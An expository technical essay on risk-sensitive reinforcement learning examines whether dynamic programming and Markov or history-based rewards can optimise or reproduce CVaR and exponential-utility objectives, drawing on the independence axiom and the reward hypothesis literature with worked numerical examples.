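Exponential utility is the only exception of this kind, as Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. They asked which objectives an idealised agent can optimise in every Markov decision process by working backwards from the last step. In each state, the agent knows the full distribution of the remaining return, not just its average, and picks the action whose distribution scores best on the objective.

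The theorem applies to episodes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The objective must also be continuous, meaning that it changes only slightly when the quantiles of the return move slightly on average. Under these conditions, even when the whole return distribution is known, the only objectives that always work are the mean, the exponential utilities (including the risk-seeking ones), and any objective that ranks distributions the same way as one of these.

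Marthe and colleagues first show that the objective must have two properties. The first is independence. If the agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion must not reverse that preference. Otherwise a choice that looks best in one state could be wrong because of what might have happened elsewhere. The second is translation, which means that adding the same amount to every outcome, such as rewards already earned, must not reverse a preference.

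By a classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous objective with the independence property ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility f. Translation then determines the shape of f. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or h. If the agent already has x, the certainty equivalent must simply move up by x:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) + f(x+h)\big) = f\big(x + \varphi(h)\big).$$

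Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0)·f′(x), so the ratio f″/f′ is the same at every level of wealth. If that ratio is zero, f is a straight line; otherwise, f is an exponential.

The square root fails on translation because adding 100 to every outcome can reverse which option it ranks higher, as the example of the sure 5 showed. CVaR passes on translation, since adding 100 to every return adds 100 to the CVaR, but it violates independence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent receives 100 or has to choose between a sure 0 and an even chance of −2 or +4. Once the agent faces the choice, the CVaR at 50% is 0 for the sure option and −2 for the gamble, so the backward method picks the sure 0. Before the coin is tossed, however, the worst half of all outcomes is the whole branch without the 100. That branch averages 0 with the sure option and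 1 with the gamble, so the gamble has the higher CVaR.

The theorem doesn't cover value-at-risk, which is not continuous in the required sense, but Marthe and colleagues note that value-at-risk also violates independence. Computing a risk measure for a given policy is easier than finding the policy that optimises it. For instance, the variance of the return can be computed backwards step by step if the mean is tracked alongside it, but the same method cannot find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance.

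The theorem requires success in every environment, so it does not rule out exceptions such as trees and single scores. It also covers only agents that use the ordinary state. Marthe and colleagues mention that adding the accumulated reward to the state makes other objectives possible but requires much more computation.

### Exponential utility with discounting

Discounting removes exponential utility from the list and leaves only the mean. Multiplying tomorrow's return by γ has the same effect on an agent's choices as multiplying β by γ, so the agent becomes less cautious over time.

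Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 or an even chance of 11 or 0 at every step, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It prefers the sure 5 as long as its effective β, which is 0.1 × 0.9^t at step t, stays above about 0.033. So it takes the sure 5 for the first eleven steps and gambles at every step after that, even though the offer stays the same.

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, prove that this pattern holds whenever there are finitely many states and actions. An optimal stationary policy may not exist, but there is always an optimal policy that becomes stationary after a fixed number of steps. If β is close enough to zero, a stationary policy is optimal from the start. In the example, an agent with β below 0.033 would gamble every time.

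The backward calculation still works if the agent tracks the time step and adjusts β accordingly. Many researchers prefer a shortcut that Porteus proposed in 1975, which discounts the certainty equivalent of the next step's value but uses the same β at every step. This nested risk measure has an optimal stationary policy, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but it is not the exponential utility of the discounted total.

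*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) develops learning algorithms for Porteus's recursion. In its example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the risky action has a slightly higher expected return (0.917 against 0.826, with the best choices afterwards). Porteus's recursion with β = 0.1 values the risky action at −47.59 and the safe one at 0, so the agent always chooses the safe action. Under exponential utility of the discounted total, the agent would choose the safe action for only about forty steps and then switch to the risky one, because its effective β would by then be small enough for the higher expected return to determine the choice.

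The May 2026 version of that paper equated the two objectives for stationary policies. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with that paper, reports that the two can rank stationary policies differently. It also reports that, if rewards are never negative and every stationary policy eventually reaches an end state, the best achievable expected value of the exponential term differs between the two objectives by at most K(1 − γ), where K is an upper limit on the average number of steps to the end. Because the exponential term lies between 0 and 1, this limit is informative only if K is below 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10 steps at γ = 0.9.

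Naskar and colleagues tested whether agents trained on Porteus's recursion behave cautiously. The agents had to cross a grid of 4 by 12 squares beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −30 for a fall. Ordinary Q-learning favoured the short route along the edge. One of the new algorithms behaved similarly with a very small β, and both new algorithms favoured routes further from the cliff with β = 10. So the recursion does make agents more cautious as β rises. The experiment cannot show how close they came to the best exponential utility of the discounted total, because the limit on the gap does not apply to negative rewards.

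## Can a reward on states and actions make the mean-optimal policy CVaR-optimal?

The theorem by Skalse and Abate requires the return under the new reward to rank every possible trajectory correctly. A designer might only need training to end with the policy that has the highest CVaR, in which case it may not matter how the new reward scores everything else. A reward on states and actions can sometimes lead to that policy, but it can fail even in a problem with only one decision.

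### A gamble that helps only after a bad start

Suppose an episode has two steps and no discounting. The first reward is 0 with probability 10% and 10 with probability 90%, whatever the agent does. Both outcomes lead to the same state, where the agent chooses between a certain reward of 2 and a gamble that gives −4 or +10 with equal probability, an average of 3. The designer wants to maximize the CVaR of the total return at α = 20%.

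An agent that remembers the first reward has four ways to behave without randomising:

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 2 (10%), 12 (90%) | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Always gamble | −4 (5%), 6 (45%), 10 (5%), 20 (45%) | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| Gamble only after 10 | 2 (10%), 6 (45%), 20 (45%) | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Gamble only after 0 | −4 (5%), 10 (5%), 12 (90%) | 11.1 | 7.5 |

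Under the last policy, the worst 20% of episodes are the 5% that end at −4, the 5% that end at 10, and 10% that end at 12. The CVaR is therefore (0.05 × −4 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.10 × 12)/0.20 = 7.5, the highest of the four policies.

An agent maximizing CVaR should gamble after a bad start and play safe after a good one. After a first reward of 0, the total will be −4, 2 or 10. If the agent plays safe after a good start, these totals are all below the usual 12, so they belong to the worst 20% whether or not it gambles after a bad one. Only their average then affects the CVaR, and gambling gives the higher average. After a first reward of 10, gambling replaces a total of 12 with either 6 or 20. The 6s lower the CVaR because they enter the worst 20%, but the 20s don't raise it because they stay outside.

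Gambling only after 0 has the highest CVaR at every α between 8.75% and 88.75%, not just at 20%. Below that range, the best CVaR is 2, which the agent gets by always playing safe or by gambling only after 10. Above it, CVaR is close enough to the mean that always gambling is best.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes, citing Lim and Malik, that the policy with the highest CVaR generally depends on history. *Return Capping* (2025) says only that it may.

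An agent without memory cannot use the best policy in the example. Gambling with some probability q, whatever the first reward was, doesn't help. The worst 20% of its safe episodes and the worst 20% of its gambling episodes together make up 20% of all episodes, and their average return is 7.0 × (1 − q) + 3.5 × q. The worst 20% of all episodes cannot have a higher average than that, so the CVaR is below 7.0 unless q is zero.

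Randomising lowers the CVaR by more than this bound requires. For q up to 2/9, the CVaR is 7 − 13q, so an agent that gambles one time in ten has a CVaR of 5.7. The same argument applies to agents that remember the first reward and randomise. Their CVaR cannot exceed that of the best policy in the mixture, so 7.5 is the highest CVaR that any policy can achieve.

### Why no new reward selects the best policy

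Now let the designer write any new reward on states and actions. Call the average new reward for playing safe R_safe and the average for gambling R_gamble. These numbers are the same after either first reward, because the state is the same. Whatever the new reward pays for the first step is also the same for every policy, so it can be left out of the comparison:

| Policy | Expected new reward from the second step | CVaR at 20% of the original total |
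|---|---|---|
| Always safe | R_safe | 7.0 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 0.9 R_safe + 0.1 R_gamble | 7.5 |
| Gamble only after 10 | 0.1 R_safe + 0.9 R_gamble | 4.0 |
| Always gamble | R_gamble | 3.5 |

Always playing safe maximizes the mean return if R_safe is higher, and always gambling does if R_gamble is higher. If the two are equal, all four policies have the same mean, so the agent could choose the policy with a CVaR of 4.0 as readily as the one with 7.5. Letting the new reward also depend on the next state makes no difference, because only its average for each action affects the mean return.

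Redefining the reward can still improve the CVaR a lot here. Under the original reward, the gamble averages 3 and the safe option 2, so the mean-optimal policy is always to gamble, which has the lowest CVaR in the table. Doubling the losses reduces the gamble's average to (−8 + 10)/2 = 1, so the agent always plays safe and the CVaR rises from 3.5 to 7.0. That is the best an agent without memory can do, and no reward on states and actions can close the remaining gap of 0.5.

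### Expected reward depends only on visits

The same obstacle exists in every Markov decision process, because a policy's expected return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. With discounting, later visits count for less:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, call visit frequencies of this kind occupancy measures. The expected return of policy π under a reward function R is then

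$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a).$$

This expression for the policy's score is linear in the visit frequencies, and the rewards the designer chooses are the coefficients. Two policies with the same visit frequencies therefore get the same score under every reward function on states and actions.

In the example, the policy that gambles only after 0 takes the gamble in 10% of episodes and the safe reward in 90%. A policy without memory that gambles at random 10% of the time takes each equally often. The first policy has a CVaR of 7.5 and the second has a CVaR of 5.7, but under any reward on states and actions, both have the same expected return.

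By a standard result, every policy with memory has a stationary, memoryless counterpart with the same expected return, at least with discounting and finitely many states and actions. In each state, the counterpart randomly chooses actions in the same proportions as the original policy does across its visits to that state, with each visit weighted by its discount. Memory therefore cannot raise the expected return above that of the best stationary policy.

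Randomising cannot raise the maximum mean return either. The visit frequencies of all policies, plotted as points, fill a solid with flat faces. Each corner belongs to a deterministic stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The mean return is linear in the visit frequencies, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, even if it also does so along a whole edge or face. Therefore, whatever reward the designer writes, at least one deterministic stationary policy is mean-optimal.

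### When the optimum can match

A designer can therefore find a reward on states and actions whose mean-optimal policies are all CVaR-optimal if and only if some CVaR-optimal policy is deterministic and stationary.

Suppose first that some CVaR-optimal policy chooses its action from the current state alone. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. Following the policy earns 1 at every step, and an agent that deviates in any state it reaches earns less. Mean-optimal policies can then differ from the intended one only in states they never reach, which doesn't affect their returns.

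This works for episodes of a fixed length and for endless ones with discounting. If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, a reward of 1 per step gives it a reason to prolong the episode, perhaps by deviating. Skalse and Abate use a version without this problem, in which the reward is 0 for the right action and −1 for any other.

Now suppose that every CVaR-optimal policy depends on the history. Any reward on states and actions still has a deterministic stationary policy that is mean-optimal, and by assumption this policy isn't CVaR-optimal. A CVaR-optimal policy can at best match its mean return under that reward, so no such reward can make a CVaR-optimal policy the unique optimum. An agent that finds a mean-optimal policy may therefore not find a CVaR-optimal one.

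Randomised stationary policies don't add a third case, at least in episodes with a fixed number of steps. Such a policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, some of which are stationary, meaning they make the same choice on every visit to a state. By the same reasoning as for the worst 20% of the mixed episodes above, the mixture can be CVaR-optimal only if every policy in it is. So if a randomised stationary policy is CVaR-optimal, a deterministic stationary one is too.

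Skalse and Abate also describe exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward. Each such set contains all the policies that use only the allowed actions in each state, for some choice of allowed actions. Gambling only after 0 uses both actions in the second state, so if it is optimal, both actions are allowed there and every policy in the example is optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If that mixture is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

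The reward of 1 for the right action is valid, but to write it down, the designer must already know a CVaR-optimal policy, which is what the agent was supposed to find. The designer must also know that no policy with memory does better. In the two-step example, a designer who compared only the two stationary policies would reward playing safe without learning that a policy with memory does better.

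### What Abel and colleagues proved about tasks in general

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward when the environment is known. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. The rankings may be partial, so a designer can leave some pairs uncompared. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest expected return.

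For each kind of task, they proved that in some cases no Markov reward works. In one fairly harmless counterexample, two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. A more serious one has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state. If both of these policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the policies that use the same action in both states are optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward works for a task such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) calls this the entailment case, because making some policies optimal entails that others are.

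Abel and colleagues also considered a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in expected return as long as each beats every unacceptable one. This makes more tasks expressible. In the environment with two states, for instance, suppose every policy is acceptable except the one that always takes the second action. No reward can make the other three equally good and this one worse. But if the first action earns more in both states, the unacceptable policy has the lowest expected return, which satisfies the looser standard.

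These counterexamples may look contrived, but CVaR can produce a ranking with the same structure. Suppose every episode passes through two different states, A and then B, and each offers the choice between a safe 2 and an independent gamble of −4 or +10. At α = 50%, the CVaR is:

- 4 if the agent plays safe in both states
- −2 if it gambles in A only, or in B only
- −1 if it gambles in both

Gambling twice is better than gambling once because a win in one state can make up for a loss in the other. When the agent gambles twice, the worst half of the episodes consists of the quarter that end at −8 and another quarter that end at 6.

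Under any reward on states and actions, a policy's score is the sum of a part for A and a part for B. The scores of the two policies that gamble once therefore add up to the same total as the scores of the other two. Under the CVaR ranking, both policies that gamble once would have to score lower than either of the others, which is impossible if the totals are equal. So no such reward reproduces this ranking, even though the ranking covers only four deterministic stationary policies.

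The optimum is easy to match in this case. Playing safe in both states has the highest CVaR, even among policies with memory, and a reward of 1 for each safe choice makes it mean-optimal. But training on this reward can make the agent worse by the designer's standard if it stops early. If an agent starts by gambling in both states and has learned to play safe in only one when training stops, its score under the new reward has risen from 0 to 1, while its CVaR has fallen from −1 to −2.

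Because of failures like this, Skalse and Abate prefer the ranking test, as do Subramani and colleagues. Skalse and Abate call the question "rather trivial" if a task is just a deterministic stationary policy, since some reward always makes that policy optimal. But the ranking test can be too strict for a small problem that an algorithm can solve exactly.

### Finding a suitable reward when one exists

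The linear formula for expected return can also be used to test whether suitable rewards exist. Abel and colleagues calculate each policy's visit frequencies and treat the rewards as unknowns, so each requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

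For a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to compare them only with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The calculation takes polynomial time in the size of the environment and the task description. However, a full ranking can be a very long description. Ten states and three actions already give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, deterministic stationary policies to rank.

They used the method to estimate how often a suitable reward exists. For each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of these sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is good evidence that such failures also occur outside hand-picked cases. But the results can't be used to estimate how often they occur for CVaR,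 because nobody aiming for a high CVaR would pick acceptable policies at random.

Another experiment used the method to teach caution. The agent had to cross a grid of 4 by 3 squares with a goal and a fire, and it slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were so careful that, in squares next to the fire, the agent chose a safe move at right angles and relied on slipping to make progress. With the reward from the linear program, a Q-learning agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learned policy differed slightly from both. A redefined reward can therefore produce cautious behaviour, provided that someone has first worked out which policies are cautious.

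The reward may also not carry over to another environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who is unsure about the environment may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if each possible environment has one.

For CVaR, the analysis is also limited because it covers only deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. In the two-step example, the only such policies are always playing safe and always gambling, with CVaRs of 7.0 and 3.5. The linear program would easily find a reward that ranks these two correctly, but the comparison would leave out the policy with a CVaR of 7.5. A positive result from the test therefore doesn't mean that the agent will reach the highest possible CVaR.

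### Replacing a random reward by its average

Expected return depends only on the average reward for each state and action. Many methods therefore replace a random reward with its average. This leaves every policy's mean return unchanged but can completely change its risk.

In the two-step example, averaging the rewards would replace the gamble of −4 or +10 with a certain 3. Always gambling would then appear to give a total of 3 or 13, with a CVaR of (0.10 × 3 + 0.10 × 13)/0.20 = 8.0, higher than the apparent CVaR of any other policy. An algorithm that optimised CVaR perfectly from these averaged rewards would therefore always gamble, but the true CVaR of that policy is 3.5, the lowest of the four policies.

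Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, worked through a similar case with a shop that can stock up to two units of a product. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, and each sale brings in 8. In each of two periods, customers want zero, one or two units with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Any unit left at the end is worth 1. If the empty shop orders two units, it earns −8, 0 or +8 in that period, depending on whether it sells zero, one or two. The average is 0, so the simplified reward for this order is 0.

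Averaging the rewards doesn't change the shop's highest expected total or the policy that achieves it. Ma and Yu also looked for the policy with the best chance of reaching a target, which is one form of value-at-risk (they did not test CVaR). For a target of 7.5, the best chance is 68.75% when calculated from the true rewards, but 25% when calculated from the averaged ones. For a target of 9, the figures are 31.25% and 18.75%.

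The averaged rewards also misrepresent how the shop could reach its target of 9. Under them, it can do so only if it orders two units, sells neither in the first period, and starts the second with full shelves. With the actual rewards, the shop would be 8 down at that point, and selling both units for 16 would bring its total only to 8, so it could not reach the target.

Ma and Yu (2018) point out in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms such as Q-learning already do this averaging implicitly, because their value functions record only expected rewards. Applying a risk measure to those values afterwards cannot recover the spread that the averaging removed.

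To avoid this, they turn each transition into a state that records the previous state, the action, the reward received and the next state. The new state determines the reward, so there is nothing left to average. They prove that every policy in the original problem has a corresponding policy in the new one with the same distribution of returns.

The new state records only the latest reward, so in a long episode it still wouldn't show the agent's total so far. In the two-step example, though, the latest reward is the total so far. First rewards of 0 and 10 now lead to different states, so the designer can give a reward of 1 for gambling in one and for playing safe in the other. This makes the policy with a CVaR of 7.5 the unique optimum.

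## Can any reward, even one that sees the whole history, rank policies as CVaR does?

A reward that depends on enough of the past can make a CVaR-optimal policy the unique optimum, as it did in the two-step example. But in general, no reward can rank all policies as CVaR does, even if it depends on the whole history, because expected rewards always satisfy independence, the rule about mixing gambles that CVaR breaks.

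### A windfall that reverses the ranking

Suppose again that the agent receives 100 if a fair coin lands heads and gets a choice if it lands tails. It can now choose either a guaranteed 3 or an even chance of 0 or 20, and α is still 50%.

Without the coin, the sure 3 has a higher CVaR than the gamble. With the coin, the tails episodes are the worst half, so CVaR is their average return, which is higher with the gamble.

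| CVaR at 50% | Sure 3 | Even chance of 0 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the coin | 3 | 0 |
| With an even chance of 100 instead | 3 | 10 |

The coin adds the same chance of the same windfall to both options, yet it reverses their order. Suppose some utility U of the total ranked the options as CVaR does. Without the coin, it would need

$$U(3) > \tfrac{1}{2}U(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(20),$$

and with the coin,

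$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(100) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(3) < \tfrac{1}{2}U(100) + \tfrac{1}{4}U(0) + \tfrac{1}{4}U(20).$$

Subtracting ½U(100) from both sides of the second line and doubling the result gives the opposite of the first line. The windfall's utility cancels whatever its value, so no choice of U satisfies both lines.

A history-based reward has more freedom. It can give every complete history its own total, so it could treat a 3 that follows a coin toss differently from a 3 without one. But it fails too if the agent also has a choice on heads. Suppose that it can then take either 100 or 3:

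| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Gamble | 10 |
| 100 | Sure 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Sure 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Gamble | 1.5 |

Under any history-based reward, a policy's score is half its average new total on heads plus half its average new total on tails. The first two policies do the same thing on heads, as do the last two, so only tails can separate the policies in each pair. To match CVaR's ranking, the gamble must have the higher average on tails in the first pair, and the sure 3 must have it in the last pair. No history-based reward can satisfy both conditions.

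This environment is a tree. That was enough to reproduce any utility of the total, but it isn't enough for CVaR. (A reward can still make the first policy the unique optimum, because matching only the best policy in one environment is an easier task.)

### The prize the agent did not win

The same problem affects a reward that a designer tunes in one environment and uses in another. In the earlier example where the coin simply pays a prize on heads, the best choice on tails changes when the prize passes 6. With a prize of 5, the sure 3 has a CVaR of 3 and the gamble has a CVaR of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. With a prize of 7, the sure option still has a CVaR of 3, but the gamble has a CVaR of 3.5.

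An agent that has just seen tails has the same history in both cases, so a fixed reward, even one that uses the whole history, must lead to the same choice in both. Suppose the designer tunes the reward for a prize of 5, and the agent correctly learns to take the sure 3. If the prize later rises to 100, the agent will still take the sure 3, and its CVaR will be 3 when it could have been 10.

A farmer might have an even chance of selling the land to a developer before planting. If the sale falls through, the pesticide dose that maximises CVaR can depend on what the developer would have paid. The designer could make the reward depend on that offer too, but would then need a different reward for each environment.

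### Which preferences a reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out which goals this covers. It treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and starts from four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
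- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A with C is at least as good as the same mixture of B with C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

By the theorem that Marthe and colleagues used, a preference satisfies these four conditions if and only if it ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) points out that an objective therefore cannot be equivalent both to an expected utility and to an objective that isn't one. If a preference violates even one of the conditions, no utility function can reproduce its ranking.

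CVaR violates independence but satisfies the other three axioms. It gives every distribution a number, so it can compare any two consistently, and that number changes continuously as the proportions of a mixture change.

When a preference satisfies all four conditions, a history-based reward can equal the change in utility at each step, as the harvest reward did for the farmer with the square-root utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* warns that such a reward may require remembering the entire past, which an agent or designer with limited resources may be unable to do.

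### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward requires one more axiom, which the paper calls temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single transition, and let A and B be two possible continuations. In the simplest case, γ = 1, one fair coin leads either to t followed by A or to B alone. Another leads either to t followed by B or to A alone. The axiom requires indifference between the two coins, because each gives the same chances of t, A and B. The general version adjusts the odds for discounting:

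$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

Here t · A means t followed by A, and ~ means "exactly as good as". The discount γ(t) may differ between transitions but must lie between 0 and 1.

The paper's Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility has the form

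$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every transition t and every history h that follows it. The derivation is short. Let A be the history h and let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0. Taking expected utilities on both sides of the axiom and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) leaves u(t · h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), and u(t) is the reward.

The square root of the total fails this test. The axiom requires any difference in utility between two continuations to shrink by the same factor, γ(t), when t comes first. Suppose t has a reward of 9. Continuations worth 16 and 0 differ in utility by 4 without t. After t, the totals are 25 and 9, and the difference is 5 − 3 = 2, so γ(t) would have to be 0.5. Continuations worth 40 and 16 differ by 2.32 without t and by 7 − 5 = 2 after it, so γ(t) would have to be 0.86, and no single value can satisfy both.

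The square root still satisfies independence, because the agent maximises its expected value. A reward with memory can therefore reproduce its ranking, although a Markov reward cannot. CVaR at 50% breaks both independence and the fifth axiom. The fifth axiom fails because, with the same continuations, its two sides tie at γ(t) = 0.47 for the first pair but at 0.57 for the second.

Some concave utilities satisfy the fifth axiom. Under exponential utility with β = 0.1, a payment of 9 multiplies every later difference in utility by e^(−0.9), or about 0.41. A Markov reward of 1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 0.59 for that payment, with a discount of e^(−0.9) on everything after it, reproduces this utility exactly. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes the same discount at every step. But it satisfies the axiom as stated only if no reward is negative, because a loss would need a discount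 above 1.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) allows multipliers above 1. Its main axiom, memorylessness, requires that adding the same past before two gambles never changes which is better. Together with the first four axioms, memorylessness gives a utility of the same form, with a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that its fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if the first four axioms hold and γ(t) is allowed to exceed 1.

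A stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1, giving the plain sum of rewards. Each part of an episode can then be optimised independently. The strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, makes only the first and last states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that it suits chess or tennis but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole routine.

Memorylessness separates CVaR from the square root more clearly than the fifth axiom does. Without discounting, it amounts to Marthe and colleagues' translation property, which CVaR has and the square root lacks:

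| Objective | Independence | Memorylessness | What can reproduce its ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | The original reward |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes | A Markov reward with a multiplier for each transition |
| Square-root utility | Yes | No | A history-based reward |
| CVaR below 100% | No | Yes | No reward, in general |

Marthe and colleagues found that only the mean and the exponential utilities have both properties. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) gives the same list in a study of route choice.

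### Where risk-averse objectives fit

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* discusses risk aversion using a different objective, the mean return minus a penalty on its variance. In its example, the first reward is 0 or 1 at random, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. An agent that can't see the first reward can't do this. The paper attributes the problem to the fifth axiom and proposes solving it by adding information about the past to the state.

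That works in the example, but the objective also violates independence. Suppose the score is the mean minus three times the variance. A certain return of 2 then scores 2, and a certain return of 1 scores 1. If each has an even chance of being replaced by 0, the first has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, for a score of −2. The second has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of −0.25. The order reverses, so even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot reproduce this objective's ranking in every environment.

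The paper does find violations of independence in constrained problems, where the agent maximises one expected reward while keeping another above a limit. An option that falls below the limit on its own may satisfy it when mixed with a safer one, which can change the ranking.

Subramani and colleagues compare the policy orderings that 17 ways of specifying an objective can express. They prove that a utility of the return is exactly as expressive as a function that assigns a value to each whole trajectory. To do so, they choose rewards that give every trajectory a different return, then use a function that identifies the trajectory from its return. They acknowledge that this requires unlimited numerical precision and allows very irregular functions, so we can infer little from the result about ordinary concave utilities.

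Functions that rate the entire probability distribution over trajectories can express strictly more objectives than expected values of a reward assigned to each trajectory. CVaR is one of these functions, and the coin example shows why a value for each trajectory isn't enough. In another example, from Subramani and colleagues, the goal is for a trajectory to occur with a probability of at least 50%, and any higher probability is no better. An expected reward that rises as the trajectory becomes more likely will keep rising past 50%.

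The comparison covers only stationary policies. A stationary policy's visit frequencies determine its distribution of trajectories, so CVaR is a function of those frequencies, though not a linear one. When policies have memory, visit frequencies no longer determine CVaR, as the two-step example showed.

### Is breaking independence a fault?

Subramani and colleagues ask whether there is much to gain from objectives that do more than assign a value to each trajectory, since with finitely many trajectories, any ranking of policies that such values cannot produce must violate continuity or independence. The answer depends on whether a reasonable objective may violate independence.

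Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin but not revealed the result. If it landed heads, the agent's choice makes no difference, and if it landed tails, the agent should want whichever option is better on its own, so the coin is no reason to change the choice. By this argument, an agent is making a mistake if its decision to gamble depends on whether the prize it lost was 5 or 7.

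An appendix to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proposes an axiom that rules out this behaviour: the best way to continue a history must not depend on pasts that didn't happen. CVaR's violation of this axiom is a form of time inconsistency. The defenders can also appeal to tradition, since *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) describes expected utility as the generally accepted standard of rational choice under risk, with independence as its crucial axiom.

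Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give two practical reasons to prefer expected utility. It lets a designer specify rewards without knowing how the environment works, and it compares imperfect policies reliably. Both reasons matter here because the reward tuned for a prize of 5 failed when the prize changed.

Their proposal for safety-critical tasks keeps independence but gives up continuity. If one outcome is so bad that no gain can justify any extra chance of it, the utility becomes a pair of numbers, the probability of avoiding that outcome and the expected reward. The agent compares the probabilities first and uses expected reward only to break ties. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward when the other route is safer, but takes it when both routes are equally safe. This is stricter than CVaR, which allows some trade between safety and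 gain. If actions nearly always differ slightly in safety, expected reward would hardly ever affect the choice.

On the other side, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should be open to ways of describing goals other than a scalar reward. One of their reasons is that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives, for which they cite the Allais paradox. This is true of CVaR but not of all risk-sensitive objectives, since maximizing the expected value of a concave utility is risk-sensitive and satisfies independence.

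In the usual version of the paradox, many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of one million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so these choices violate independence.

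This is weaker support for CVaR than it might seem, because no CVaR level reproduces the common pattern. Below 90.25%, CVaR favours the sure million in the first choice but never the five million in the second. Above 90.25%, it favours the riskier option both times. People who break independence in this way are therefore not following CVaR. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also distinguishes people's goals from their behaviour, so on its view the paradox doesn't determine what an agent's goals should be.

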